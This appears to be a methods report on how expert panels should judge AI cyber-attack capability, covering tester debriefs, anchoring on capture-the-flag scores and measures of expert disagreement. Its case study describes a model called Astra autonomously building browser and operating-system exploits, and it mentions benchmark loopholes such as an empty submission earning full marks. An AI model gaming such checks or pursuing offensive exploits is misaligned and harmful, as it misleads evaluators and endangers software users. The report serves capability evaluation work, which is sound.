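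In a debrief for a cyber panel, each tester would first write an account alone, preferably on the day the test ends. Testers who discuss the test before writing tend to settle on a shared story, much as experts in an open meeting settle on a shared number. Notes taken during the test help a lot. The Army tells its observers to record the time of everything they see so they can merge their notes later.

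The interviewer then builds a timeline. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) gives a short version of the critical decision method in which the interviewee tells the story, the interviewer turns it into a timeline, and the interviewee corrects it. For an AI model's run, the interviewer can build the timeline from the logs and compare it with the written account. *Critical Incident Technique*, from the US health research agency AHRQ, recommends that a timeline also include what the person thought and perceived at each point. One entry might record that the model repeated a failed command for the sixth time at 2:10 p.m. and that the tester considered ending the run.

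Next, the interviewer asks about the important moments. Hoffman's form has three columns, for the timeline entry, the question and the answer, so that every answer refers to a particular event. Useful questions for a tester include:

- What did you tell the model here, and what do you think it would have done if you had said nothing?
- What did you see that made you think it was stuck?
- Would a less experienced tester have noticed?
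- Have you seen a person or another model use this approach?

Testers' answers in a debrief usually combine observation and inference, and the interviewer has to separate them. A tester might say that the model gave up because it didn't understand the login system. What the tester saw was the model sending the same failing request 14 times and then stopping, and the tester inferred the lack of understanding from that. Another possible explanation is that the test software cut off the error message.

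Each claim from a debrief needs a reference to the transcript passage that supports it. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same rule for language models that search logs, because the models sometimes report things that are clearly not there. People misremember too, and the rule makes their mistakes easier to find.

The last question is what would change the tester's mind. In the login example, the tester might say that seeing the model succeed when it could read the whole error message would do so. The organizers can then fix the software and run the test again, perhaps the same afternoon.

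### OpenAI's expert-led assessments of Astra

OpenAI gave no details of the expert assessments behind its August 7 announcement. On September 1, it briefly described Astra's exploits against a hardened browser and operating system. The system card, published two days later, has a fuller account.

The experts were OpenAI employees. They could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they could not give it knowledge or ideas, or steer its research. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and builds, and common research tools. It also had web access and a great deal of computing power, and could run up to 64 subagents, which are helper agents that work on parts of a problem.

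In the browser test, Astra had a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

OpenAI's September 1 account omits the weaker build and the running times. The browser result stands despite the later disclosure, because Astra succeeded against the official release. But the disclosure raises the question of whether Astra met the "without human intervention" part of OpenAI's threshold, since a person noticed the missing protections and sent Astra back to work. That seems closer to correcting the target than to steering the research. A debrief would quote the exact message so that readers could judge.

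Other omissions matter more. OpenAI mentions "several" evaluations but describes two, and it doesn't give the number of experts, the number of attempts or the cost. It also withholds product names and detailed configurations, which is reasonable because some users may not have installed the fixes yet.

The number of attempts could change a panel's estimate considerably. Suppose an expert has no prior view of how often Astra succeeds against such targets and uses a standard rule that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The expert would estimate a 75% chance of success on the next similar target if Astra had succeeded in two of two attempts, but only 37.5% if it had succeeded in two of six.

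A debrief could also help explain why OpenAI's experts and Irregular reached different results on hardened targets. The interviewer would ask both teams to list every protection and whether it was on or off. Details like these can show that a finding is less serious than it first appears. For example, Irregular reported that Astra found a previously unknown flaw in an up-to-date phone. The flaw let an app that could already read text messages change or delete them, but not take over the phone.

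### From a story to a coded statement

The panel's evidence file needs short entries that experts can compare, so someone has to turn each interview into coded statements. But Wong (2003), in *Critical Decision Method data analysis*, observes that the method's two key publications do not explain well how to analyze interview data.

A useful coded statement includes the claim, its strength, its scope and the counter-evidence. A claim is strong if the log shows it directly and a second reader agrees, moderate if the log is also consistent with another explanation, and weak if it depends on the tester's memory or opinion. The scope covers the target, the defenses, the human help and the time allowed.

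In this invented example, a tester spends a week running a model against a simulated company network. The model starts with an ordinary employee's account and must reach a research server. The tester writes: "It was frightening. It got to the research server by a route I'd never seen, and I hardly touched it. It can't keep track of a long job, though, so most runs fell apart. It would beat most mid-sized companies."

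According to the logs, the model had six runs of up to eight hours each. It reached the server only in run 4, after the tester had sent it two messages suggesting where to look. Three other runs ended when the simulated network crashed. In run 2 the model gave up after five hours, and in run 6 it was still making progress when time ran out.

| What the tester wrote | Statement for the panel | Strength | Scope | Counter-evidence |
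|---|---|---|---|---|
| It got to the research server | The model reached the server in one run | Strong | One simulated network with no defenders, and two hints | It never reached the server without hints |
| I hardly touched it | The tester sent two messages, both suggesting where to look | Strong | Run 4 | The model had already listed that area among 12 to examine |
| A route I'd never seen | The route was new to this tester | Weak | A tester who mostly works on web applications | A colleague found a published description of a similar route |
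| It can't keep track of a long job | The model gave up in one run | Moderate | Run 2, after five hours | Three failures were crashes, and run 6 was still progressing |
| It would beat most mid-sized companies | None; the organizers file this as the tester's opinion | – | – | – |

The coded statements show that the model had only two runs without hints that did not crash, and that it was still working when one of them ended. This doesn't support the conclusion that the model can do the task almost unaided, which a panelist might draw from the tester's story alone. It also doesn't support a success rate of about 17%, which a panelist might infer from the score alone, one success in six. An expert asked for the unaided success rate should therefore give a very wide range, and the organizers have a good reason to repair the network and run the test again.

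Two people should code each interview separately so that the organizers can check whether the categories are clear. Raw agreement is misleading when one category is much more common than the other. Suppose two coders sort 40 statements into observations and inferences and agree on 34, or 85%. If each calls three-quarters of the statements observations, they would agree 62.5% of the time by chance alone (0.75² + 0.25²). A common correction divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible:

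corrected agreement = (0.85 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) = 0.60

This is decent but not high. The coders should discuss the six statements they disagreed on and rewrite the definitions.

### Weaknesses of testers' accounts

One spectacular run can dominate a tester's memory of a week in which little else worked. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first counting how often a behavior occurred among the successes and among the failures, and an interviewer can do the same before discussing any single run. It also helps if the interviewer chooses which runs to discuss. Dubois and colleagues suggest including suspiciously quick successes, runs that came close to a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. One verified success is enough to show that a model can break into a product, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed if the number of attempts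 is unknown.

Testers are also judging their own work, and someone whose setup performed badly may prefer to blame the model. The Army lets a participant lead an after-action review and relies on the others for a fuller account. This is reasonable for training, but a panel needs more protection against bias. An outsider should conduct the interview, and the people who code it should not know what result the organizers expect.

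Short tests make models look weaker than they are. Kirgis and colleagues cite research on cyber agents in which performance kept rising with each tenfold increase in the amount of text the model could process and produce. In the Astra browser test, the first success would have counted as a failure under a 24-hour limit. A coded statement should therefore read "not within eight hours" instead of "cannot", and note whether the model was still making progress when the test ended.

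The hardest problem is what to conclude when testers never see a skill. They may have used poor instructions, or the model may have refused. OpenAI calls its own evaluations a lower bound on what its models can do. Repeated failures still provide some evidence that a model lacks the skill. If a model had a 20% chance of success per run, it would fail ten independent runs in a row only about 11% of the time, and twenty runs about 1% of the time. This assumes that the runs were fair and independent. If the same fault spoiled all of them, they provide no evidence about skill. The debrief should therefore record how the testers tried to elicit the skill, including different instructions, better tools, more time and a version of the model trained not to refuse.

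### Should testers sit on the panel?

A company could give testers seats on the panel or only have them testify before it. The case for seats is that much of what testers know is hard to write down. A tester may have a justified sense that a model was close to succeeding without being able to point to a line in the log that shows it, so a panel without testers may misread the evidence.

However, the other experts may defer to the people who were there, and the same event can count twice. Suppose three testers watched one striking run and put the model's chance of success at 80%. Their testimony moves the six other panelists from 40% to 50%. Averaging all nine estimates equally gives 60%, compared with 50% if the testers testify but their estimates are left out. The run has then raised the result twice, through the testimony and through the testers' own estimates. The testers may be right,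 but their three estimates are not independent because they watched the same run.

It seems better, by default, for testers to testify to the panel than to join it. Like a developer's staff, they would answer questions and then leave. The organizers could still publish the testers' own estimates separately. A tester could also be a full member of a panel about a model they had not tested, which would keep most of the expertise available.

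The experts who supervised Astra's runs checked the strongest evidence that it met the Critical threshold. OpenAI has not disclosed whether they also helped decide that it did.

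## Anchoring on headline capture-the-flag scores

Anchoring occurs when a number that people see early influences their later estimates more than the evidence justifies. If experts read on the first page of an evidence file that the model solved 93% of a set of CTF tasks, the number may influence their estimates of things the tasks don't measure, such as whether a criminal group would get past a security team. Even if the file also contains 40 coded statements from a debrief, the percentage is probably what they will remember.

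### The size of the effect

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people often estimate by adjusting from an initial value, and that they usually adjust too little. They called this anchoring. In one demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

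Later researchers usually express the effect as the gap between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much answers vary within a group. If experts' estimates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a gap of 7.5 points. In *Many Labs Replication Project*, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated four anchoring questions from a 1995 study with 36 groups of participants. The effect appeared in every group on every question, and the average effects ranged from 1.17 to 2.42, compared with 0.93 in the original. However, the replication's anchors contained some real information, such as that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet or that it is lower than 45,500 feet, so part of the difference in participants' guesses may have been reasonable.

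*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and reports an average effect size of 0.825, which remains large after a correction for unpublished null results. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was random, was mentioned only incidentally or measured something other than the quantity being estimated. The same was true when participants had incentives or help in resisting the anchor. *Anchoring in economics* covers 53 studies of how much people would pay or accept for something, and reports a moderate effect, weaker than in the early experiments.

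Professional training offers little protection against anchoring. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 29 studies in which people decided on damages or prison terms. Among legal professionals, the effect size was 0.49 when a case with an anchor was compared with one without, and 0.84 when a high anchor was compared with a low one. The effects for laypeople were 0.64 and 0.94, but the differences between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Correcting for publication bias lowered the averages across both groups to 0.40 and 0.62. Security experts judging a model do different work from lawyers setting damages, but both have to turn a complicated file into a number without a formula.

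Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence for the kind of adjustment that Tversky and Kahneman proposed. Bystranowski and colleagues describe two current rival explanations. One is that the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. The other is that the anchor changes only how people use the answer scale, not what they believe. Asking experts for contrary facts should help if the first explanation is right. If the second is right, it might help more to ask for a concrete estimate, such as how many of twenty products the AI model can break into.

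### Updating on a score

A CTF score is also evidence. An expert who raises an estimate after learning that a model solved 93% of the tasks has made a mistake only if the increase is larger than the score justifies.

Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that a model meets some capability threshold, then sees its capture-the-flag score. The expert believes a score this high is twice as likely from a model that meets the threshold as from one that doesn't. The odds should therefore rise from 3:7 to 6:7, or a probability of about 46%. If the expert instead raises the estimate to 70%, it has risen by 40 percentage points when the score justified an increase of about 16.

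A high score justifies a much smaller update once a benchmark is nearly saturated. If 90% of the models that meet the threshold would score above 93%, and so would 80% of those that don't, a score above 93% should move the same expert only from 30% to about 33%, even though it looks just as impressive as before.

In practice, nobody knows exactly how much a score should move an expert. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) offers a partial solution, which its experiments apply to language models. The researchers compare informative anchors with irrelevant ones and calculate an index for each:

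anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and 1 means that estimates moved in full proportion to it. Suppose people who see an informative 60 or 30 answer 48 and 34 on average, which gives an index of 0.50. Others, who know the same numbers are irrelevant, answer 44 and 38, for an index of 0.21. An irrelevant number should not change estimates at all, so the 0.21 is pure anchoring. The difference of 0.29 shows how well people distinguish information from noise.

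The legal studies suggest that people don't distinguish relevant anchors from irrelevant ones very well. Compared with no anchor, relevant numbers had an effect of 0.59 and irrelevant numbers had an effect of 0.52. In some experiments, participants followed a prosecutor's demand even when they knew it was random.

### Why experts notice the percentage

A CTF percentage is precise, allows direct comparison between models, and usually comes out on release day. A debrief takes longer to write up and has no single number to compare with last year's. AISI published its Zero Energy results three months after OpenAI released Astra, and by then anyone following the subject had seen the launch-day scores. OpenAI has retired its own CTF set, but percentages from newer benchmarks have the same advantages.

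A precise score like 93.4% may anchor experts more strongly than a round one. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)* (2018) reviews a paper whose six studies tested whether people adjust less from a precise anchor than from a round one. The concern is plausible but not well established, since the first study had only 43 participants.

The scores are also less precise than they look. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% on Cybench, but only on the 37 tasks that Anthropic could run. Murray and colleagues counted all 42 tasks in the benchmark's online files, assumed the model would have failed the five missing ones, and got 48%.

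A CTF score may have a weaker anchoring effect because anchors have less influence when they measure something other than the quantity being estimated. The score is the share of puzzles solved, whereas experts usually estimate the chance of an attack. But both are percentages, which makes it easy to base the estimate on the score.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Leaked answers and loopholes can make a model look much more capable than it is. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compares scores obtained through such flaws with scores that reflected the intended skill in five cases. The flaws added between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most extreme case, an empty submission could earn full marks. The researchers chose cases with a confirmed flaw, so the average benchmark is presumably much less distorted. Astra's drop from 100% on the original ExploitBench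 to 39% on recent flaws may be partly due to this kind of problem.

Deliberate gaming seems to be a smaller concern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' apparent capabilities on benchmarks that developers might have optimized for with their apparent capabilities on other benchmarks. It found no statistically significant sign that developers tuned models to particular tests or reported scores selectively.

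Accurate scores on isolated puzzles can still mislead experts. An attacker who succeeds at each of seven steps 90% of the time completes the whole chain only 48% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in which most people preferred to bet on such a chain over a simple 50% chance, which they attribute to anchoring on the 90%. An expert who has just read a high success rate on single puzzles could similarly overestimate the chance that a whole intrusion succeeds. People make the opposite error when only one success is needed. With a 10% chance per attempt, at least one of seven attempts succeeds 52% of the time, which is more than people expect. Someone anchored on the small chance of a single attack could therefore underestimate the risk from many attackers.

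Weak scaffolding makes scores too low. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again. Murray and colleagues recount that in Cybench's original tests, most models solved some tasks that had taken the fastest humans less than 11 minutes, but none that had taken longer. AISI later tested five models, including some of the same ones, with its own scaffolding. Each reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks that had taken humans up to 32 minutes. An expert who had anchored on the original results would have underestimated these models.

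Once a benchmark is saturated, as Cybench is, its scores also stop showing further improvement. Anchoring on headline scores can therefore make experts' estimates too high or too low, depending on the benchmark and the model, so organizers can't correct the error by telling experts to lower every estimate by the same amount.

### Signs of anchoring in the SaferAI studies

Every expert in SaferAI's malware pilot worked from the same 25% baseline. Three of their first estimates on the two easiest tasks were 25%, 25.1% and 25.5%, which look like the baseline plus little or nothing. Starting from the baseline was sensible, because the organizers wanted to know how much the model would add. But if the baseline was wrong, the error probably affected every estimate, because the experts did not first give a figure of their own.

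Some participants noticed that the rising order of difficulty nudged estimates upward, and one expert's written reasoning shows this happening. After explaining why the hardest task was more demanding, the expert wrote, "I'll grade it a bit higher than the previous one," and estimated 65%, five points above their last answer. The increase may have been correct, since a model that can solve harder tasks should help criminals more. The pilot can't separate the effect of order from the effect of difficulty because every expert saw the tasks in the same order.

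Another expert in the pilot changed reference points after hearing the others, deciding to think less about whether the task was hard and more about whether it was "representative of a real network environment". The resulting estimate was 37%.

In the December 2025 report, Murray and colleagues warn about anchoring at an earlier stage. They gave reviewers a finished baseline model to check, which may have drawn the reviewers' estimates toward it. They suggest having several experts build models separately and then reach a consensus, which would cost more. One reviewer caught all three probabilities the team had falsified, which is mildly reassuring, but large errors are easier to notice than modest ones. The ransomware panelist who answered with a third of the baseline seems to have made the opposite mistake and ignored the baseline.

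None of this evidence isolates the effect of a headline score. Both studies asked about the hardest task a model could solve, so the experts judged task descriptions, not a percentage for a whole benchmark. No published experiment appears to have varied how it presented CTF scores to cyber experts and measured the change in their judgments.

### Countermeasures

The most direct remedy is to have experts read the debrief and the cyber range results and record an estimate before they see the CTF score. They could then revise the estimate and explain the change, which would show organizers how much the score influenced each expert. However, the first estimate can also become an anchor and lead experts to give the score too little weight. The method also fails if experts already know the score, so it works best before release. Any specialist asked about Astra in September 2026, for example, could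 have seen its perfect ExploitBench score in the news.

Randomizing the task order would address what the pilot's participants noticed. Each expert may still be influenced by the previous task, but the effects should partly cancel out when the organizers average the answers. With five tasks, five different orders are enough for every task to appear once in each position. To keep experts from sorting the tasks by difficulty themselves, the organizers would have to show the tasks one at a time and leave out the human solve times, even though they are useful evidence. SaferAI has not tried randomizing the order, and doing so would not reduce the influence of a percentage at the top of the file.

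Organizers can also ask experts to consider the opposite, by giving the best reason a score might overstate the danger and the best reason it might understate it. The nearest evidence in the legal studies, on the effect of adding a competing number, is mixed. When an anchor was compared with no anchor, its effect was 0.40 with a competing number and 0.63 without one. When high and low anchors were compared, the effect was larger with a competing number (1.18 versus 0.84), though that difference could be chance. Asking for reasons takes little effort and seems worthwhile, but organizers shouldn't assume it works.

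Asking for the lowest and highest values before the best guess, as IDEA does, is meant to stop experts from anchoring on their own guess. Tversky and Kahneman showed that the form of the question matters. One group gave values that the truth should have had a 10% chance of falling beyond, but it fell beyond them 24% of the time, so the group was too confident. A second group saw typical answers from the first and judged the odds for each. They were too cautious, giving an average probability of 34% to events that occurred 26% of the time. This evidence is only about the width of ranges, and someone who has already seen "93%" may still choose lowest, highest and best values that are all too high.

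Showing failures next to successes gives experts more than one number to start from. The first page could say that a model solved 93% of the CTF tasks, completed two of ten cyber range runs and never got past a fully hardened target. Bystranowski and colleagues found a somewhat smaller anchoring effect when a case contained several other numbers, but only two results in their data came from such cases. They also cite an analysis of negotiation experiments that found the same tendency. Neither finding was statistically significant. The better argument for including failures is that experts need them to judge the risk, whether or not they reduce anchoring.

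Organizers might reduce anchoring more by changing how a panel works than by searching for experts who are immune to it. Some evidence for this comes from a study of AI judges in a wargame, though people may behave differently. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a player stated the odds that an action would succeed, and an AI model decided how difficult the action was. A correlation of −1 between the two would mean that the judge had simply repeated the player's number. For the same AI model, changing the judging method moved the correlation by 0.46 or 0.62, while changing the model under the same method moved it by at most 0.33.

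### A test with two panels

A small experiment could measure how the position of a headline score affects experts' estimates. The organizers would write one evidence file about one model and randomly assign experts to two panels, balancing attackers, defenders and AI evaluators between them. The CTF percentage would appear on the first page for one panel and on the last page for the other, with everything else identical. After reading the whole file, each expert would privately estimate how often a specified criminal group with full access to the model would succeed against a specified company.

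Both panels would have the same information when they answered, so the same correct estimate would apply to both, and a systematic difference between them would have to come from the order. The organizers would therefore not need to know how much the score should count.

The comparison should use estimates made before any discussion. In the malware pilot, two groups read the same material in the same order, but their views diverged during discussions of the earlier tasks. By the fifth task, first estimates averaged 70% in one group and 37.5% in the other. If only one group had seen a headline score first, the organizers might have wrongly attributed this gap to anchoring.

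A difference of 10 percentage points would be large enough to matter. It would be at least as large as the whole increase that the pilot's experts attributed to the AI models of early 2025, which was 5 to 10 points over the baseline. The number of experts needed depends on how much their answers vary. In the pilot, first estimates had a standard deviation of about 12 points on the fourth task and 18 on the fifth, so 15 is a reasonable assumption. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate formula is:

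experts per panel = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

| True difference between the panels | Experts per panel | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 142 | 284 |
| 10 points | 36 | 72 |
| 15 points | 16 | 32 |
| 20 points | 9 | 18 |

With 36 experts per panel, an observed difference of more than about 7 points between the panels' averages would be statistically significant. If the averages were equal, the organizers could be fairly confident that the true difference was below 10 points.

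Splitting a normal nine-person panel in two would be nearly useless, because it could reliably detect only differences of about 30 points or more. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes an anchoring replication with this problem. The replication's result was compatible with both no effect and an effect much larger than the original.

At the acceptance rate of SaferAI's ransomware panel, organizers would have to approach about 344 people to get 72. Recruiting should be easier for this test because it needs perhaps an hour of each person's time rather than weeks. Having each expert judge two models would further reduce the number of people to approach. Each expert would see the score first for one model and last for the other, and half of the experts would get the reverse arrangement. If an expert's two answers have a correlation of 0.5, 18 people in total could detect a 10-point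 difference. However, some of them would guess the purpose of the test when they reached the second file.

Finding no difference would not prove that headline scores are harmless, since a number on the last page might influence experts as much as one on the first. A variant could test this by giving both panels two accurate but very different scores, such as Astra's 100% and 39%, and changing which one comes first. The legal studies found larger effects when comparing high and low anchors. If the effect here matched their corrected average of 0.62, the organizers would need about 41 experts per panel, but the effect could well be smaller because everyone would eventually see both scores.

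## Measuring disagreement between experts

A panel that agrees and a panel split into two camps can have the same average estimate, so organizers need to measure disagreement too. The malware pilot is a useful example because Murray and colleagues published every estimate. The table shows estimates from the five experts whose answers the organizers kept. Each expert estimated a criminal group's chance of making working malware if the hardest task the AI model could solve was the fourth, a hard Python puzzle.

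| Expert | Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

The standard deviation of the five estimates rose from 12.4 to 14.0 percentage points after the discussion, so the panel as a whole disagreed more. But the range shrank from 20 points to 5 in group A and from 3 points to 0 in group B. Experts moved toward the others in their discussion group, and the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. The difference between the groups accounted for 64% of the squared variation in the estimates before the discussion and 98% after it.

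By the same calculation, discussion reduced the overall spread on the three easier tasks and increased it on the two hardest.

| Task | Standard deviation before | After | Gap between groups before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 4.1 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 8.8 | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| 5 (hardest) | 18.2 | 18.6 | 32.5 | 33.7 |

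The split may have arisen because the organizers happened to put the more worried experts together, rather than because of discussion. On the first task, before the experts had discussed any of the puzzles, all three in group A gave higher estimates than both in group B. Randomly dividing five people into groups of three and two would leave no overlap between the groups' estimates 20% of the time.

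### Why the groups disagreed

Group A reasoned that many cybercrime groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. They also thought the harder puzzles came close to the real work of writing malware. Group B thought the puzzles were isolated problems, whereas malware development is messy and involves many interdependent problems. They added that few people know how to use a language model effectively.

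The groups disagreed about the inference gap, or what a model's ability to solve a puzzle implies for a real crime. They had no test results to dispute, because the model was hypothetical and the organizers had told everyone what it could solve. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more CTF tasks won't help, and recommend tests closer to the real outcome, such as uplift studies.

Both groups thought that criminals often lack skill, but group A expected the model to make up for this, while group B expected unskilled criminals to get little out of it. Both could be right about different criminals. Suppose that gangs able to use the model well succeed 60% of the time and all others stay at the 25% baseline. If 23% of gangs can use it well, the average chance is 33%, which is group B's answer. Group B had other reasons too, but the example is a reason to replace the original question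 with two narrower ones: what share of gangs could use such a model well, and how often would those gangs succeed?

### Spread on a single question

For probabilities, the standard deviation and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates) are usually enough. The standard deviation is more sensitive to outliers. On the pilot's first task, one expert's first estimate of 75% raises the standard deviation of all seven experts' answers from 3.7 points to 17.9, but the interquartile range stays below 10. The interquartile range is therefore more useful when an extreme answer may be a misreading, and the standard deviation is more useful when the expert who gave it may know something the others don't.

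Neither measure shows whether experts have split into camps. A panel that answered 30%, 39%, 48%, 57% and 66% would have almost the same average and standard deviation as the pilot's experts had after discussing the fourth task, but its estimates would be evenly spread. Organizers of a small panel should publish every estimate, without names.

Differences in percentage points can also understate disagreements about small probabilities. Experts who answer 1% and 5% are only four points apart, but in a risk model that multiplies its factors, the higher answer produces five times as much expected harm. Ratios are a better way to compare estimates of small probabilities and of counts, such as the number of attacks per year.

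### Intraclass correlation for repeated ratings

When the same experts rate several models, or several levels of AI ability, organizers can use the intraclass correlation to check whether ratings differ more between models or levels than between experts. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe this statistic as the variance of interest divided by the total variance.

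In the pilot, the variance of interest is the variance between tasks, because a model that solves harder tasks should be more useful to criminals. The unwanted variance has two parts. Some experts gave consistently higher or lower estimates than others (bias), and the rest is variation that neither the task nor the expert's general tendency explains. There are two versions of the measure:

absolute agreement = task variance ÷ (task variance + bias variance + remaining variance)

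consistency = task variance ÷ (task variance + remaining variance)

The five experts' published answers on all five tasks give these results:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between tasks | 102 | 140 |
| Variance from bias | 78 | 81 |
| Remaining variance | 63 | 52 |
| Absolute agreement | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Consistency | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Discussion increased agreement as measured by the intraclass correlation, although the standard deviation rose on the two hardest tasks. Both can happen because the intraclass correlation compares the differences between experts with the differences between tasks. After the discussions, the experts distinguished more sharply between easy and hard tasks, so their differences from one another were relatively smaller. Organizers can therefore raise the intraclass correlation without improving anyone's judgment, by adding an obviously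 harmless model to the set. All of these numbers are rough because there were only five experts and five tasks.

According to Liljequist and colleagues, an intraclass correlation below 0.5 indicates poor reliability and researchers often consider values above 0.8 or 0.9 good or excellent, but what is good enough depends on the use. They recommend reporting both the consistency and absolute agreement versions when consistency is higher, since the gap is a sign of bias. For a capability threshold, absolute agreement matters more, because two experts can rank ten models in the same order and still disagree about which are above the threshold.

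### Krippendorff's alpha for ordered verdicts

Some panels give verdicts in ordered categories, such as "below High", "High" and "Critical". These have no fixed distance between them, so a standard deviation would be arbitrary. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, handles such categories. It also works with any number of raters and with missing answers, which is helpful when experts drop out. Its general form is:

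alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the experts agree no more than they would by chance. In this invented example, three experts judge six models.

| Model | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| Q | Below High | Below High | High |
| R | High | High | High |
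| S | High | High | Critical |
| T | High | Critical | Critical |
| U | Critical | Critical | Critical |

Of the 18 verdicts, 5 are "below High", 7 are "High" and 6 are "Critical". The calculation follows the steps for ordered data in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011).

For each model, the organizers first count the mismatched pairs of verdicts and divide by two, the number of raters minus one. Model Q has two mismatched pairs, so it adds 1 to the total for "below High" paired with "High". Models S and T each add 1 to the total for "High" paired with "Critical".

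Next they calculate the distance between each pair of categories by adding half the verdicts in each of the two to all the verdicts in any categories between them. For example, the distance from "below High" to "Critical" is 2.5 + 7 + 3 = 12.5. They square the distances, so large disagreements count for much more than small ones. Finally, they multiply the numbers of verdicts in each pair of categories, which shows how often those verdicts would be paired by chance.

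| Pair of verdicts | Observed mismatches | Product of counts | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below High and High | 1 | 5 × 7 = 35 | 6² = 36 |
| High and Critical | 2 | 7 × 6 = 42 | 6.5² = 42.25 |
| Below High and Critical | 0 | 5 × 6 = 30 | 12.5² = 156.25 |

With 18 verdicts, the formula is:

alpha = 1 − 17 × (1 × 36 + 2 × 42.25) ÷ (35 × 36 + 42 × 42.25 + 30 × 156.25) = 0.73

Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80, so these verdicts would support only a tentative conclusion. If Expert 3 had called model Q "Critical" instead of "High", alpha would fall to 0.50. A version of alpha that doesn't use the order of the categories gives 0.52 in both cases, because every mismatch counts equally.

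Alpha can be misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If 17 of the 18 were "Critical" and one was "High", alpha would be 0 because the verdicts would barely vary between models. With only one model, any disagreement gives an alpha of 0, so a panel that judged only GPT-6 Astra would have to report its individual verdicts instead of alpha.

### The ransomware panel

Experts on SaferAI's ransomware panel gave ranges as well as best guesses, so the organizers could check whether experts were less confident when they disagreed with the rest of the panel. For each expert, Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The expert at 0.8 mostly gave wider ranges when further from the group, while the expert at 0.08 was about as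 confident far from the group as close to it.

Murray and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign that experts are responding rationally to disagreement, assuming that they all have the same information. Members of a mixed panel have different information, so a threat analyst who disagrees with eight penetration testers about the number of ransomware gangs may have good reason to be confident. The correlation also can't show who is right, since the whole group may be far from the truth, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. It is best used to decide whom to question. For example, a facilitator could ask a confident outlier what the others are missing.

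The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, whereas the number of attacks has no upper limit. Experts who expect a very capable AI to have a very large effect may all give probabilities close to 100% but differ tenfold in their estimates of a quantity.

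The panel's discussion suggests that experts also agreed more when the benchmark resembled the step they were judging. For initial access, they generally agreed that an AI limited to the easier tasks would hardly help. The harder tasks involved exploiting the kinds of flaws that let attackers in, so an AI that could do them might bring the chance of success close to 100%.

The probability that the victim pays was among the most disputed. Many experts found it hard to infer anything about this step from a hacking benchmark. Some argued that a strong AI would find more valuable data to threaten victims with, and would write more persuasively for criminals with poor English. Others replied that company policy often determines whether a victim pays. Experts also disagreed about whether an AI that was better at hacking would be better at negotiating. In older models, an improvement in coding usually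 came with an improvement in everything else, but some experts thought newer training methods could produce a model that was excellent at hacking but no better at negotiating.

### Security experts and CVSS scores

Security experts disagree about ordinary software flaws as well as hypothetical AI models. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the industry's standard way to rate software flaws. A rater answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into a severity band from None to Critical. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate common types of flaws. The participants had an average of 6.5 years of experience with the system.

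The worst results came from a question called Scope, which asks whether a flaw affects anything beyond the security boundary of the vulnerable component. On each of the five flaws for which the researchers analyzed it, about 60% of raters said no and 40% said yes. Two raters picked at random would agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. One participant also compared people's answers to coin tosses.

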